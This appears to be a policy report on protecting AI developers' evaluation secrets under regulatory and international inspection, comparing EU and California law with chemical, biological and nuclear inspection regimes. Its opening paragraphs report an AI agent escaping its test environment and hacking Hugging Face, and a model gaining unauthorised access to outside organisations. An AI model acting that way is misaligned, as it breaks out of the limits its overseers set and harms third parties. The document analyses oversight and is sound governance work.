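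Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an October Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests followed two incidents over the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient. Virkkunen said on 14 October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, and that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

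These questions concern safeguards more than capability, and the reported ones do not cover anything like Firm A's task-by-task scores. But they show that a developer cannot count on the documents it volunteers to satisfy the AI Office.

Lawyers quoted in the coverage dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, but Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The Commission's case is stronger if the escaped model was already on sale, or was a version of one that was. The two provisions are much harder to reconcile for a model that has never been released.

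Firm A's model is unreleased, and a training trigger has to work during training, when the Act's application is least certain. This dispute therefore matters more to such a trigger than the wording of Articles 91 and 92 does. The matter was still open on 4 December 2026, when Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

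### When disclosure is a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. Federal law allowed the agency to publish some of the data and to consult it when assessing competitors' products. Whether this was a taking depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

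| Date of submission | What the law then provided | Could disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No express promise of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, under certain conditions |
| From 1 October 1978 | Advance notice of how the EPA could use and disclose the data | No |

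The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether Monsanto had invested in reliance on a reasonable expectation of secrecy. The federal Trade Secrets Act, which punishes officials who disclose secrets without legal authority, did not by itself create such an expectation. Justice O'Connor, dissenting in part, thought that publishing even the oldest data would be a taking. She wanted further findings on how Monsanto had expected the data to be used within the government.

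Congress could therefore reduce the risk of paying compensation by announcing its terms first. If a statute provided that developers' data would go to international inspectors, a company that later applied for permission to train a large model could hardly claim surprise. But the Supreme Court limited this reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers. It treated Monsanto's permission to sell hazardous chemicals as a special benefit, but refused to treat the sale of ordinary produce as one. Permission to train a dangerous model seems closer to Monsanto's permission, though Firm A would argue that writing software is an ordinary business.

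*Monsanto* also affects whether inspectors may reuse a company's method. The court accepted that the EPA might take property by consulting Monsanto's data to evaluate a competitor's application, even if it published nothing. If the United States promised Firm A that inspectors would use the firm's elicitation method only on the firm's own model, and inspectors then tried it on Firm B's model, Firm A might have a claim.

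The other leading case, *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*, concerned a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each cigarette brand by relative amount. The state could publish the lists if this "could reduce risks to public health". The companies disclosed brand-specific ingredients only under a guarantee of confidentiality, if at all, according to the opinion of the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 2002 the court held that the law was an unconstitutional taking. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the court found that publication would expose trade secrets and probably have severe economic consequences for the companies.

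The precedent is weaker than the result suggests. Holland & Knight (2004) explain that the three judges wrote separately, and that the lead opinion and the dissent agreed on the legal test but not on the outcome. The court also blocked the law before anything was published, whereas in *Monsanto* the remedy was to seek compensation afterwards. An order that stops disclosure protects a developer much better than compensation does, because no payment can make a published method secret again.

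### X.AI v. Bonta

A current case in California tests how far these precedents protect AI developers. The state's law AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, the cleaning methods and the dates of collection (PPC Land, 2026). The law covers systems released since January 2022, except those used solely for security, operating aircraft or national defence.

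AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects California's attorney general to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short disclosure that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. It feared that California would demand more, and in January it asked the federal district court to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

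xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues first that AB 2013 takes its property. xAI claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods for cleaning them, because rivals who knew these things would acquire the data they lacked. It calls the law an outright appropriation, or "per se" taking, since publishing a secret ends the owner's right to exclude others from it.

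Alternatively, xAI argues that the law is a regulatory taking, meaning a rule that burdens property so heavily that the government must pay the owner. Courts judge such claims by the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI says that it began investing in early 2023, before the bill was introduced, and that its competitors would benefit most from the law. It cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly* for the rule that a state must show more than a possible benefit before it destroys valuable trade secrets.

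xAI's second claim is that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. It asks for strict scrutiny, a demanding test under which a law survives only if California can prove that it serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to that interest. The third claim is that the law is too vague. The law does not define "dataset", and xAI says it cannot tell whether a high-level summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages.

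Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. On the property claim, *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes his view that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. But he found xAI's complaint too general to establish that its own were. According to PPC Land, xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or significantly larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

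xAI came closer on free speech. Bernal thought that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, since it gives people information for choosing between products, and he applied a less demanding test called intermediate scrutiny. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim, which is less than the likelihood an injunction requires. On vagueness, he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty, and he considered the record too thin to decide the claim in its favour.

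The ruling therefore leaves open whether California can force a developer to publish a genuine trade secret about its training data. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) doubts that AB 2013 would ever require this. A company could state that it filters its data without revealing how. Hattingh knows of no successful per se claim over a trade secret, and thinks xAI should have expected regulation of such a new industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have also posted summaries without going to court. xAI's best argument is probably that the law applies retroactively. Loring (2026) points out in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that developers had no notice of the duty when they built the older systems the law covers.

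Bernal's reasoning on trade secrets would also be a problem for Firm A. To protect its elicitation method, Firm A would have to tell a judge how the method differs from those other developers already use. Courts can keep that explanation confidential under protective orders, as they have with training data in copyright cases, but a company that relied on general statements about the value of secrecy would probably lose.

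xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California's brief in July described the required disclosures as "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state. Its case page, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues for a relaxed standard of review when a law promotes accurate information about commercial products. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

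The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The question is fair because AB 2013's list of topics is open-ended. The court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the district court has paused its proceedings until the appeal ends.

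Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, thinks the California case could invalidate or weaken transparency laws across the country, and notes that xAI also sued Colorado in April over that state's AI Act. However, this appeal concerns only temporary relief, so xAI could win it and still lose at trial.

### Disclosure in confidence to an official body

xAI's strongest objections apply to publication. Its motion complains that AB 2013 gives companies no way to mark information as confidential, and both Hattingh and Sokhansanj suggest that disclosure to regulators would be less open to challenge. If Firm A gave its elicitation method to a regulator in confidence, competitors still would not have it and most of its commercial value would survive. The method would also remain a trade secret, as it would under Article 39 of TRIPS.

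xAI's argument about the right to exclude could in theory apply to confidential disclosure as well, since Firm A would no longer be able to exclude the government. The case on which xAI relies most heavily, *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), makes that unlikely to succeed. There the Supreme Court held that California took property by giving union organisers access to farms, but added that health and safety inspections required as a condition of a permit will generally not be takings. An inspection tied to permission to train a large model fits that description fairly well.

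The First Amendment also treats the two kinds of disclosure differently. Bernal distinguished laws that make a company speak directly to the public from those that make it report to the government, and placed AB 2013 in the first, stricter category before finding that it probably regulated commercial speech. But laws that require reports to the government can also face strict scrutiny, which the Ninth Circuit applied in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) to a law that made social media companies report on their content policies to the state. Firm A would find that precedent of limited use, because a test score is much less contentious than a company's definition of hate speech.

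Firm A could still delay an inspection of its premises by refusing entry, since the Fourth Amendment usually requires officials to get a warrant when a business owner does so. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a workplace safety agency could get a warrant without evidence of a violation if it showed that it had chosen the site under a neutral inspection plan. A similar plan for AI developers would allow routine inspections, provided that a statute authorized them.

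The Trade Secrets Act would require a US agency to have clear legal authority before passing Firm A's method to an international body. Under *Monsanto*, that authority should exist before the agency collects the data. If the agency promised to keep the method within the US government and Congress later ordered a transfer, Firm A could claim that the government had broken a promise the firm had relied on.

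### Trade secret redactions under SB 53

California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, requires both publication and confidential reports. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and a report on each new model they release. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

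Sokhansanj describes such provisions as a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of takings claims but may make the laws less transparent. Hattingh expects SB 53 to survive challenges more easily than AB 2013, because it exempts trade secrets and because preventing major loss of life is a stronger public interest than informing consumers.

Firm A could use the redaction rule to publish a statement that it had tested its model's research ability without disclosing how. It might also try to redact the 66%, though its claim to secrecy there would be weaker. SB 53 lets the company make the first decision about what to redact. Under the five-year rule, investigators could compare the full text with the published version, but the law does not provide for routine independent review of whether the redactions were justified.

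SB 53's confidential reports may be more useful for a training trigger. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. This duty can cover a model that a company uses but has not released, whereas EU law may exclude such a model under its research exemption. However, the summaries need not include task-by-task results or the elicitation method, and SB 53 does not provide for sharing the reports with an international body.

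### Employees who talk to outside evaluators

Evidence can leave a company through official demands, but also through staff who talk to outside evaluators, and the limits on what staff may share are in dispute. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

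The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face hack. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

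Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes briefing an evaluator can still share more than company policy permits. Staff who cannot tell where the limit lies will probably tell an inspector less than they are allowed to. At Firm A, the engineers who built the elicitation method are best placed to explain whether the 66% is sound.

Existing whistleblower protections do not clearly cover such conversations. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, to report a suspected violation of law. Neither law mentions private evaluators or international inspectors.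 Unless the legislation implementing an AI agreement protected disclosures to inspectors, a Firm A engineer who told them about the 66% could lose their job and face a trade secrets claim.

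## The chemical weapons regime for confidential information

Firm A's engineers would speak more freely to inspectors if they knew what would happen to the information afterwards. Chemical companies have had detailed rules on this since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit their plants. The convention's Confidentiality Annex sets the main rules for handling company secrets, and the longer OPCW Policy on Confidentiality, which member states adopted later, adds detail.

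The convention bans chemical weapons, but industry uses many of the same ingredients in ordinary products. It therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by their relevance to weapons and how widely industry uses them. Member states declare plants that handle these chemicals above set quantities, as well as large plants that make certain other organic chemicals. OPCW inspectors check the declarations.

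### A secret process at a declared plant

In a hypothetical example, a British company makes a flame retardant that falls under Schedule 2 because a weapons maker could turn it into a nerve agent. The company's secret is a combination of catalyst and temperature that wastes less raw material than its competitors' processes do.

A British company that handles a chemical covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention tells the government how much of it the company makes and uses, and the government passes the figures to the OPCW. The declaration does not include the catalyst or reaction temperature. According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK government's guide for inspected firms, inspectors arrive with little or no knowledge of a site's manufacturing processes.

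The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits the organisation to requiring the minimum information it needs to do its job, and obliges it to specify that information as precisely as possible. A facility agreement applies these rules to a single plant by setting out which areas inspectors may enter, what access they have to records, how they take and analyse samples, and how the plant stores confidential papers. The British company would want its agreement to give inspectors the production totals but not the reactor's control settings.

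For a Schedule 2 plant, the OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice and usually sends two to four inspectors, who may stay up to 96 hours. British officials accompany them, partly to help the company protect its secrets. After a briefing and often a tour, the inspectors visit the plant and then go through its records. They compare the amounts of the chemical that the company bought, made, used, sold and lost as waste. This comparison, called a mass balance, usually covers three years. If the amounts do not balance, some of the chemical may have gone into weapons.

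The mass balance reveals a little of the company's confidential information. It shows an inspector how much raw material goes into each tonne of product, so the inspector can tell that the process is efficient, but not what makes it efficient.

Managed access protects the rest. The treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, lists measures that an inspected state may take. The state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. It may have inspectors choose a sample of buildings to enter rather than open them all, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It may also limit chemical analysis to testing for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. This last measure is probably the most useful to the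 flame retardant company, because a full analysis of a sample could identify the company's catalyst.

The treaty sets out these measures for challenge inspections, in which one state demands a short-notice inspection of a site in another. No state has requested one, according to the UK government. Companies can use similar measures in routine inspections, but the guide advises them to do so sparingly, because regular use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more requests for information.

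Documents that inspectors need only for one plant, such as site plans and photographs, may stay there under lock and key. Inspectors may not record anything they learn by accident that is unrelated to compliance. The revised OPCW Policy on Confidentiality (OPCW, 2017) treats even dust on an inspector's clothes as a possible source of information, so inspectors may have to change their clothes, clean their instruments or, as a last resort, leave equipment behind. Before the inspectors leave, British officials make sure that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent.

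The inspectors' report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The company sees a draft and can point out sensitive business information. In The Hague, only staff who need the report for their work may read it, and the OPCW keeps a record of everyone who does. Files carry codes so that, as far as possible, they do not directly identify the plant. The OPCW must give a state 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state's territory. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, but their duty under the annex not to disclose secrets has no end date.

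If necessary, the OPCW puts the report into a less sensitive form before sending it to anyone other than the inspected state. For the flame retardant plant, the edited report might state that the declared quantities were accurate but leave out the figures for each batch. Every member state routinely receives the annual declarations, however sensitive, so a competitor's government may learn how much the company makes but not its production process.

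### The three levels of classification

The OPCW policy sorts confidential information into three levels according to how much damage disclosure could do to a state, a company or the convention itself, and how much advantage it could give someone else.

| Level | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Harms the interests of a state or company, or the convention's credibility | General reports on verification, routine confidential correspondence |
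| Protected | May cause substantial damage | Unpublished information about production processes, inspection reports, facility agreements |
| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | Samples and their analysis, process flow diagrams, process settings, lists of customers with the quantities sold |

A state's declarations can fall into any of these levels, depending on how sensitive the state considers them. The definitions cover only damage, so officials have to decide how much weight to give a competitor's advantage. For most trade secrets the omission makes little difference, because an advantage to a competitor also damages the owner.

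If inspectors see sensitive information that nobody has classified, they must treat it as Highly Protected, the highest level, unless the inspected state specifies otherwise. For example, an inspector who sees the reactor temperature on a screen must protect it at that level even if the company did not say it was secret. If the temperature is irrelevant to compliance, the inspector may not write it down.

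The state that supplies the information decides its classification level. The company has no such right, and Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, pointed out that the draft annex did not mention proposals from companies. Greco suggested that states take companies' views into account where necessary. British practice goes further by requiring the plant to agree to the inspection report's classification. The OPCW's Director-General classifies documents that OPCW staff produce, but anything they draw from a state's confidential information normally keeps at least its original level.

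Lowering or removing the classification of information requires written consent from the state that supplied it. If the state sets no time limit, the classification lasts indefinitely. Releasing declassified information to the public requires separate approval. According to a supplement to the OPCW's handbook on declarations, OPCW (2008), the organisation does not publish even unclassified information from a state without that state's consent.

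### Secrecy and the duty to show compliance

A state may not use confidentiality to conceal a violation. Under the OPCW policy, calling information confidential does not reduce a state's obligation to show that it is complying. The Verification Annex requires a state facing a challenge inspection to allow as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it allows less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. For example, it can partly uncover a piece of equipment or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

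The state and the inspectors may also disagree about whether a fact is relevant. They must consult each other, but if the inspectors still think the fact bears on compliance, the state cannot object to its inclusion in their preliminary findings. The state does decide how secret the fact is. This division seems sensible, because a state that also decided relevance could remove any awkward fact from the report.

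If a company withholds the records needed for a mass balance, or keeps inspectors out of buildings they need to see, the inspectors may record an "uncertainty". The UK government says this is very rare, and damaging because it suggests to other members that the state is not complying. A British company could also face prosecution.

The rule is weaker when a state has no alternative to showing the secret. The state can make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors and still fail, and the treaty does not clearly require it to reveal the secret in that case. Chemical inspectors can usually avoid this problem because they have several ways to check whether a plant is making a weapon, but inspectors assessing Firm A might have only one way to confirm the 66%.

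### Firm A's files under the chemical rules

If an AI agreement copied the OPCW's system, State X would classify Firm A's information. A general description of the model's architecture, such as its network type and size, would probably be Protected, like unpublished technical information about an industrial product. The exact configuration would be Highly Protected, like the settings of a chemical process. It would stay at Firm A, and inspectors would not normally need to see it.

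The evaluation logs resemble the analysis of a chemical sample, so they would also be Highly Protected. They contain the prompts and the model's answers, so anyone who took them away would also have much of the elicitation method. Inspectors could read them on Firm A's premises and leave with only the number of tasks the model passed, the margin of error and a note on whether repeat runs agreed. Their report would be Protected. If the agreement required states to declare scores, every member would receive the 66% score, whatever classification State X gave it.

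The elicitation method would also be Highly Protected and stay on site. Inspectors could read it in a locked room on a computer with no network connection, then run it on fresh tasks. They could report what they learned in a less sensitive form, for example by stating that the method stayed within the permitted computing budget and did not use the answers. State X could not keep that statement out of the preliminary findings if the inspectors considered it relevant.

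Keeping the method on site would protect it less well than the same rule protects a chemical process, because an inspector cannot carry out a reactor but may remember most of two pages of prompts. Erasing the inspectors' laptops would not remove what they remember. The five-year secrecy agreement would probably outlast the method's commercial value, but it would protect the method only if inspectors kept to it.

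The OPCW's classification system also does not apply to papers that never leave the plant, so The Hague has no copy of them. If State X challenged the finding six months later, a review panel would depend on Firm A having kept the right version of its method. The inspectors could reduce this risk by taking away a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. They could also leave a copy at Firm A under a seal that neither side could open alone.

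The model's weights should not leave Firm A. The OPCW prefers to analyse chemical samples on site and sends them to outside laboratories only when it has to. Such a sample is a tiny part of what the plant makes, and the laboratory eventually destroys or returns it, whereas a copy of the weights would be Firm A's entire product.

### How the chemical industry came to accept inspection

Chemical companies did not at first welcome the idea of foreign inspectors in their plants. Greco dates the change in attitude to the late stages of the negotiations, which had gained momentum after chemical weapons were used in the Iran–Iraq war and relations between the United States and the Soviet Union improved. The main Western industry associations then supported the treaty in principle but insisted on protection for business secrets.

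Chemical industry representatives met negotiators regularly in Geneva. At a conference in Canberra, many industry associations offered to monitor and regulate themselves to help complete the Chemical Weapons Convention. In June 1991 they submitted joint proposals for checking that companies were not making weapons. CSIS, a Washington think tank, later credited the US chemical industry with valuable technical and policy contributions to the inspection procedures.

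The chemical industry had practical reasons to cooperate. As Greco notes, many governments already monitored chemical plants closely to protect health and the environment, so companies were used to having officials on site. The convention also restricts trade in some listed chemicals with countries that have not joined, which gave exporters a reason to want their governments to join. An AI agreement could create a similar incentive if its members sold advanced chips only to each other.

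Companies did not get everything they wanted. They strongly supported facility agreements, because these take account of each plant's secrets, but Sweden proposed dropping them as too expensive. CEFIC, the European industry association, wanted a proposed system of additional inspections to be limited to looking for the most dangerous chemicals, partly to protect confidential information. Most Western governments thought this limit would make the inspections ineffective.

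Trial inspections helped turn general worries about secrecy into practical questions. France proposed a separate confidentiality annex in 1989, and several governments tested procedures at their own sites. The United Kingdom held four trials at military facilities, letting inspectors choose at random which places to see. It concluded that inspectors could do their job without learning military secrets, even at sites that stored nuclear weapons. The United States tested an East German proposal under which inspectors start with the least intrusive checks and go further only if the results require it. Several trial reports found that cooperation between inspectors and site staff was essential for settling confidentiality disputes quickly.

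The governments were testing their own proposals, so their conclusions were likely to be favourable. Even so, the trials showed negotiators which protections worked in a real building. AI companies could run similar trials at little risk by using an old model whose architecture and elicitation methods no longer gave them an advantage.

### The failure of the biological weapons protocol

Negotiators then tried and failed to do something similar for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but has no system for checking compliance. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* describes how talks on an additional agreement, or protocol, began in 1995 and collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001.

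The draft had many confidentiality rules. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces a version that closely follows the chemical annex. This version has the same need-to-know rule, much the same two classification factors and the same right for states to classify their own information. Some of its protections were stronger than the annex's. Staff would have had to keep secrets indefinitely under their secrecy agreements, and a state could have objected to an employee being cleared to see information about its territory.

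The US objected that these rules could not protect secrets inspectors might work out from what they saw. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, which rejected the draft, Mahley (2001) explained that a biological plant's total capacity could reveal the size of its market and its potential profit. Even the ordinary arrangement of its equipment could show a competitor how to work more efficiently. A company would have to hide so much that it would look suspicious, and it still could not be sure that inspectors had learned nothing. Rivals could also make false accusations that the company could disprove only by revealing more.

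*U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown, 2021), a set of slides from the US Commerce Department, contrasts biological inspections with chemical and nuclear ones, in which inspectors count critical materials. Counting is much less useful in biology, because a bacterium such as E. coli weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can copy itself every 15 minutes. A tiny stock can become a large one within days, so inspectors would have to look more closely at the production line, where the trade secrets are.

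Brown also describes a US trial visit to a government-owned site. The visitors learned a limited amount of proprietary information and became more worried about the areas they could not enter, even though their hosts offered other ways to reassure them. The US government concluded that a site could hardly ever prove it was not doing weapons work. This was a single trial, and the government that ran it was sceptical of the protocol, but it shows how managed access can increase suspicion when inspectors have no simple substitute for seeing the hidden areas.

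The heads of three US associations, representing the drug, biotechnology and animal health industries, raised similar concerns in a letter that Brown quotes. They objected even to visits meant only to clarify a declaration, regarding such visits as challenge inspections with a low threshold and a significant risk to companies' research. But Seachrist reports in the trade publication BioWorld that the industry would have accepted extensive declarations and challenge inspections.

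Supporters of the protocol thought the visits were worth the risk. An article from the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, cites Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, who thought a commercial plant would be the ideal cover for a weapons programme. If inspectors might visit declared plants, the programme would have to move to a secret site, where it would be harder to run and more suspicious if discovered. CSIS brought together more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from industry to plan trial inspections. It believed that drug and biotechnology companies could be as useful as chemical companies had been.

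The talks also failed for reasons other than confidentiality. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that they would have reached an impasse even if the United States had not withdrawn its support. Russia wanted definitions that might have shielded its own suspected weapons programme, Iran and others wanted to remove export controls, and many developing countries wanted guaranteed aid. Mahley also complained that another delegation had asked to remove all references to confidential business information from the text, on the grounds that only a few advanced countries cared about it.

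The confidentiality objection was powerful mainly because the United States also thought the visits would not catch anyone. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant biological sites, and argued that inspectors could visit only a few of them, chosen almost at random. A government that expects no benefit from inspections has little reason to risk its companies' secrets. If the visits had seemed likely to expose a weapons programme, the same risks might have been negotiable, as they had been for chemical weapons.

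### Listed substances and secret methods

AI resembles the chemical industry in the number of sites that matter. Training the most capable models takes very large data centres, which are hard to hide and few companies can afford. States could list and regularly inspect these data centres, using compute accounting as a kind of mass balance.

The secrets are closer to those in biology. A chemical inspector tests a sample for listed substances, and whether one is present doesn't depend on the process the plant used. The convention can therefore let companies cover their equipment and limit the analysis to presence or absence. Firm A could similarly ask inspectors to report only whether the model reached 60%. This would hide the model's exact score and the details of its answers, but the result would still depend on the elicitation method, so State X or a rival could dispute it if inspectors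 had not examined that method.

Managed access also protects the wrong information for Firm A. The convention lets a state shield material unrelated to chemical weapons, which usually includes a flame retardant company's catalyst. Firm A's elicitation method, however, is directly related to whether its model has reached the training trigger. Under a rule copied from the convention, Firm A could hide its customer list and probably its architecture, but would have a weak claim to hide the method.

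The East German idea of starting with the least intrusive checks could still limit how often anyone had to read Firm A's method. Inspectors would first try their own prompts and tools, and a sound score at or above 60% would settle the matter. If they fell short, they could try a sealed run of Firm A's method on fresh tasks. One or two inspectors, acceptable to both State X and the body, would read the method on site only if the model passed and State X disputed the result.

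That sequence works only if Firm A admits that it has a better method, which it has little reason to do. Chemical inspectors can search a building for an undeclared production line, but a set of prompts may be one file among millions. Inspectors could compare the computing time Firm A spent on testing with the tests it declared, which would be the best equivalent of a mass balance. A large gap would give them grounds to ask for the missing logs. The comparison would not help much if the better method used little computing time.

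## Industrial secrets in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections, known as safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. At a uranium enrichment plant, the design of the machines is the operator's most valuable commercial secret, and a state that learned the design could use it to make material for a bomb. Governments argued for more than a decade over how much of these plants inspectors could see.

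### The duty to protect secrets

The IAEA's Statute, adopted in 1956, forbade staff to disclose industrial secrets they learned through their work. Later safeguards documents developed this duty, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces the main ones. The earliest is INFCIRC/66, a general inspection system from 1965 that binds a state once the state's own agreement includes its terms. It requires the IAEA to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", a phrase that the draft treaty on artificial superintelligence repeats. Staff may reveal a secret only to the Director General and to colleagues he or she has authorised to know it.

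INFCIRC/153 is the model agreement for states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons. Its paragraph 5 repeats the duty but tightens the rules on publication. Under INFCIRC/66, the 35-state Board of Governors could publish summarised lists of items under safeguards without asking the states concerned, and needed their agreement only to publish more. Under paragraph 5, the Board needs their agreement even to publish a summary of the nuclear material under safeguards. The agency may give the Board specific information about a state, but only as far as its safeguards work requires.

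Other paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 limit what the agency learns in the first place. The agency may require only the minimum information it needs, and a state can ask it to examine especially sensitive designs on the state's own premises. A state may also request a special "material balance area" around a commercially sensitive process step, so that inspectors can account for nuclear material by measuring what enters and leaves the area, without studying the step itself.

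The Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors wider access so they can look for nuclear activities a state has not declared. Article 7 lets the state ask for managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, or information that could help others build weapons. These arrangements must not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

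Article 15 requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure, which the Board approves and periodically reviews. The regime must cover the handling of information, staff employment terms and the procedure after an alleged breach, but the details are left to the agency and its Board. Iran has complained of leaks.

### From a state's file to a public conclusion

The confidential file on a state can include accounting records, laboratory results, building plans and satellite images. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) sorts the contents into information from the state, from the agency's own inspections, and from other sources such as news reports and tips from other governments. Analysts compare these sources roughly once a year. They consider a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole instead of judging each plant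 in isolation, an approach IAEA (2014) calls the state-level concept.

For each material balance area, the agency calculates how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is, and it reports these conclusions to the state. Under the Additional Protocol, it must also give the state its broader conclusions every year.

The agency's staff then combine their conclusions on all states in an annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which goes to the Board and is not public. The Board authorises the release of a much shorter Safeguards Statement. For states with both kinds of agreement and a completed evaluation, the agency usually reports that it found no sign of diversion or undeclared activities and concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If a state has no Additional Protocol, the conclusion covers only the material it declared.

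The public therefore gets one standard sentence for dozens of states and some totals. Hiroshima for Peace cites 2,262 inspections, 676 checks of plant designs and 140 visits under the Additional Protocol in one reporting period, as pandemic restrictions eased. Readers can't learn anything about a particular company's technology from these figures.

A capability finding could be as short as the standard safeguards sentence, but it would be harder to make anonymous. The safeguards sentence covers a whole country and usually reports that nothing is wrong. A finding that Firm A's model had passed 60% would identify one company's product and reveal something commercially important, even if it left out the exact score.

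### How a US company asks for protection

The IAEA deals with governments, so a company has to ask its own government to withhold a secret from the agency. In the United States, most civilian nuclear companies ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them. The procedure is in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*.

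The NRC normally sends the IAEA the information that companies submit for safeguards. A company may ask the NRC not to send a document physically if it is particularly sensitive and the company customarily keeps it confidential. The company must make the request when it submits the document, identify the sensitive part and give full reasons. An ordinary request to keep the document from the public is not enough.

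The NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the US promise to cooperate with the IAEA. It also considers the IAEA's duty to protect secrets, so a general fear of leaks would probably not persuade the NRC. If the NRC grants the request, it chooses a location where the IAEA can still examine the document. The NRC can also withhold some information from examination entirely, but only when doing so is consistent with the US safeguards agreements.

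State X could adopt a similar rule for AI. Firm A would submit its evaluation records, mark the elicitation method as particularly sensitive and explain what a competitor would gain from it. State X's regulator would then keep the method in a secure office, where international assessors could read it.

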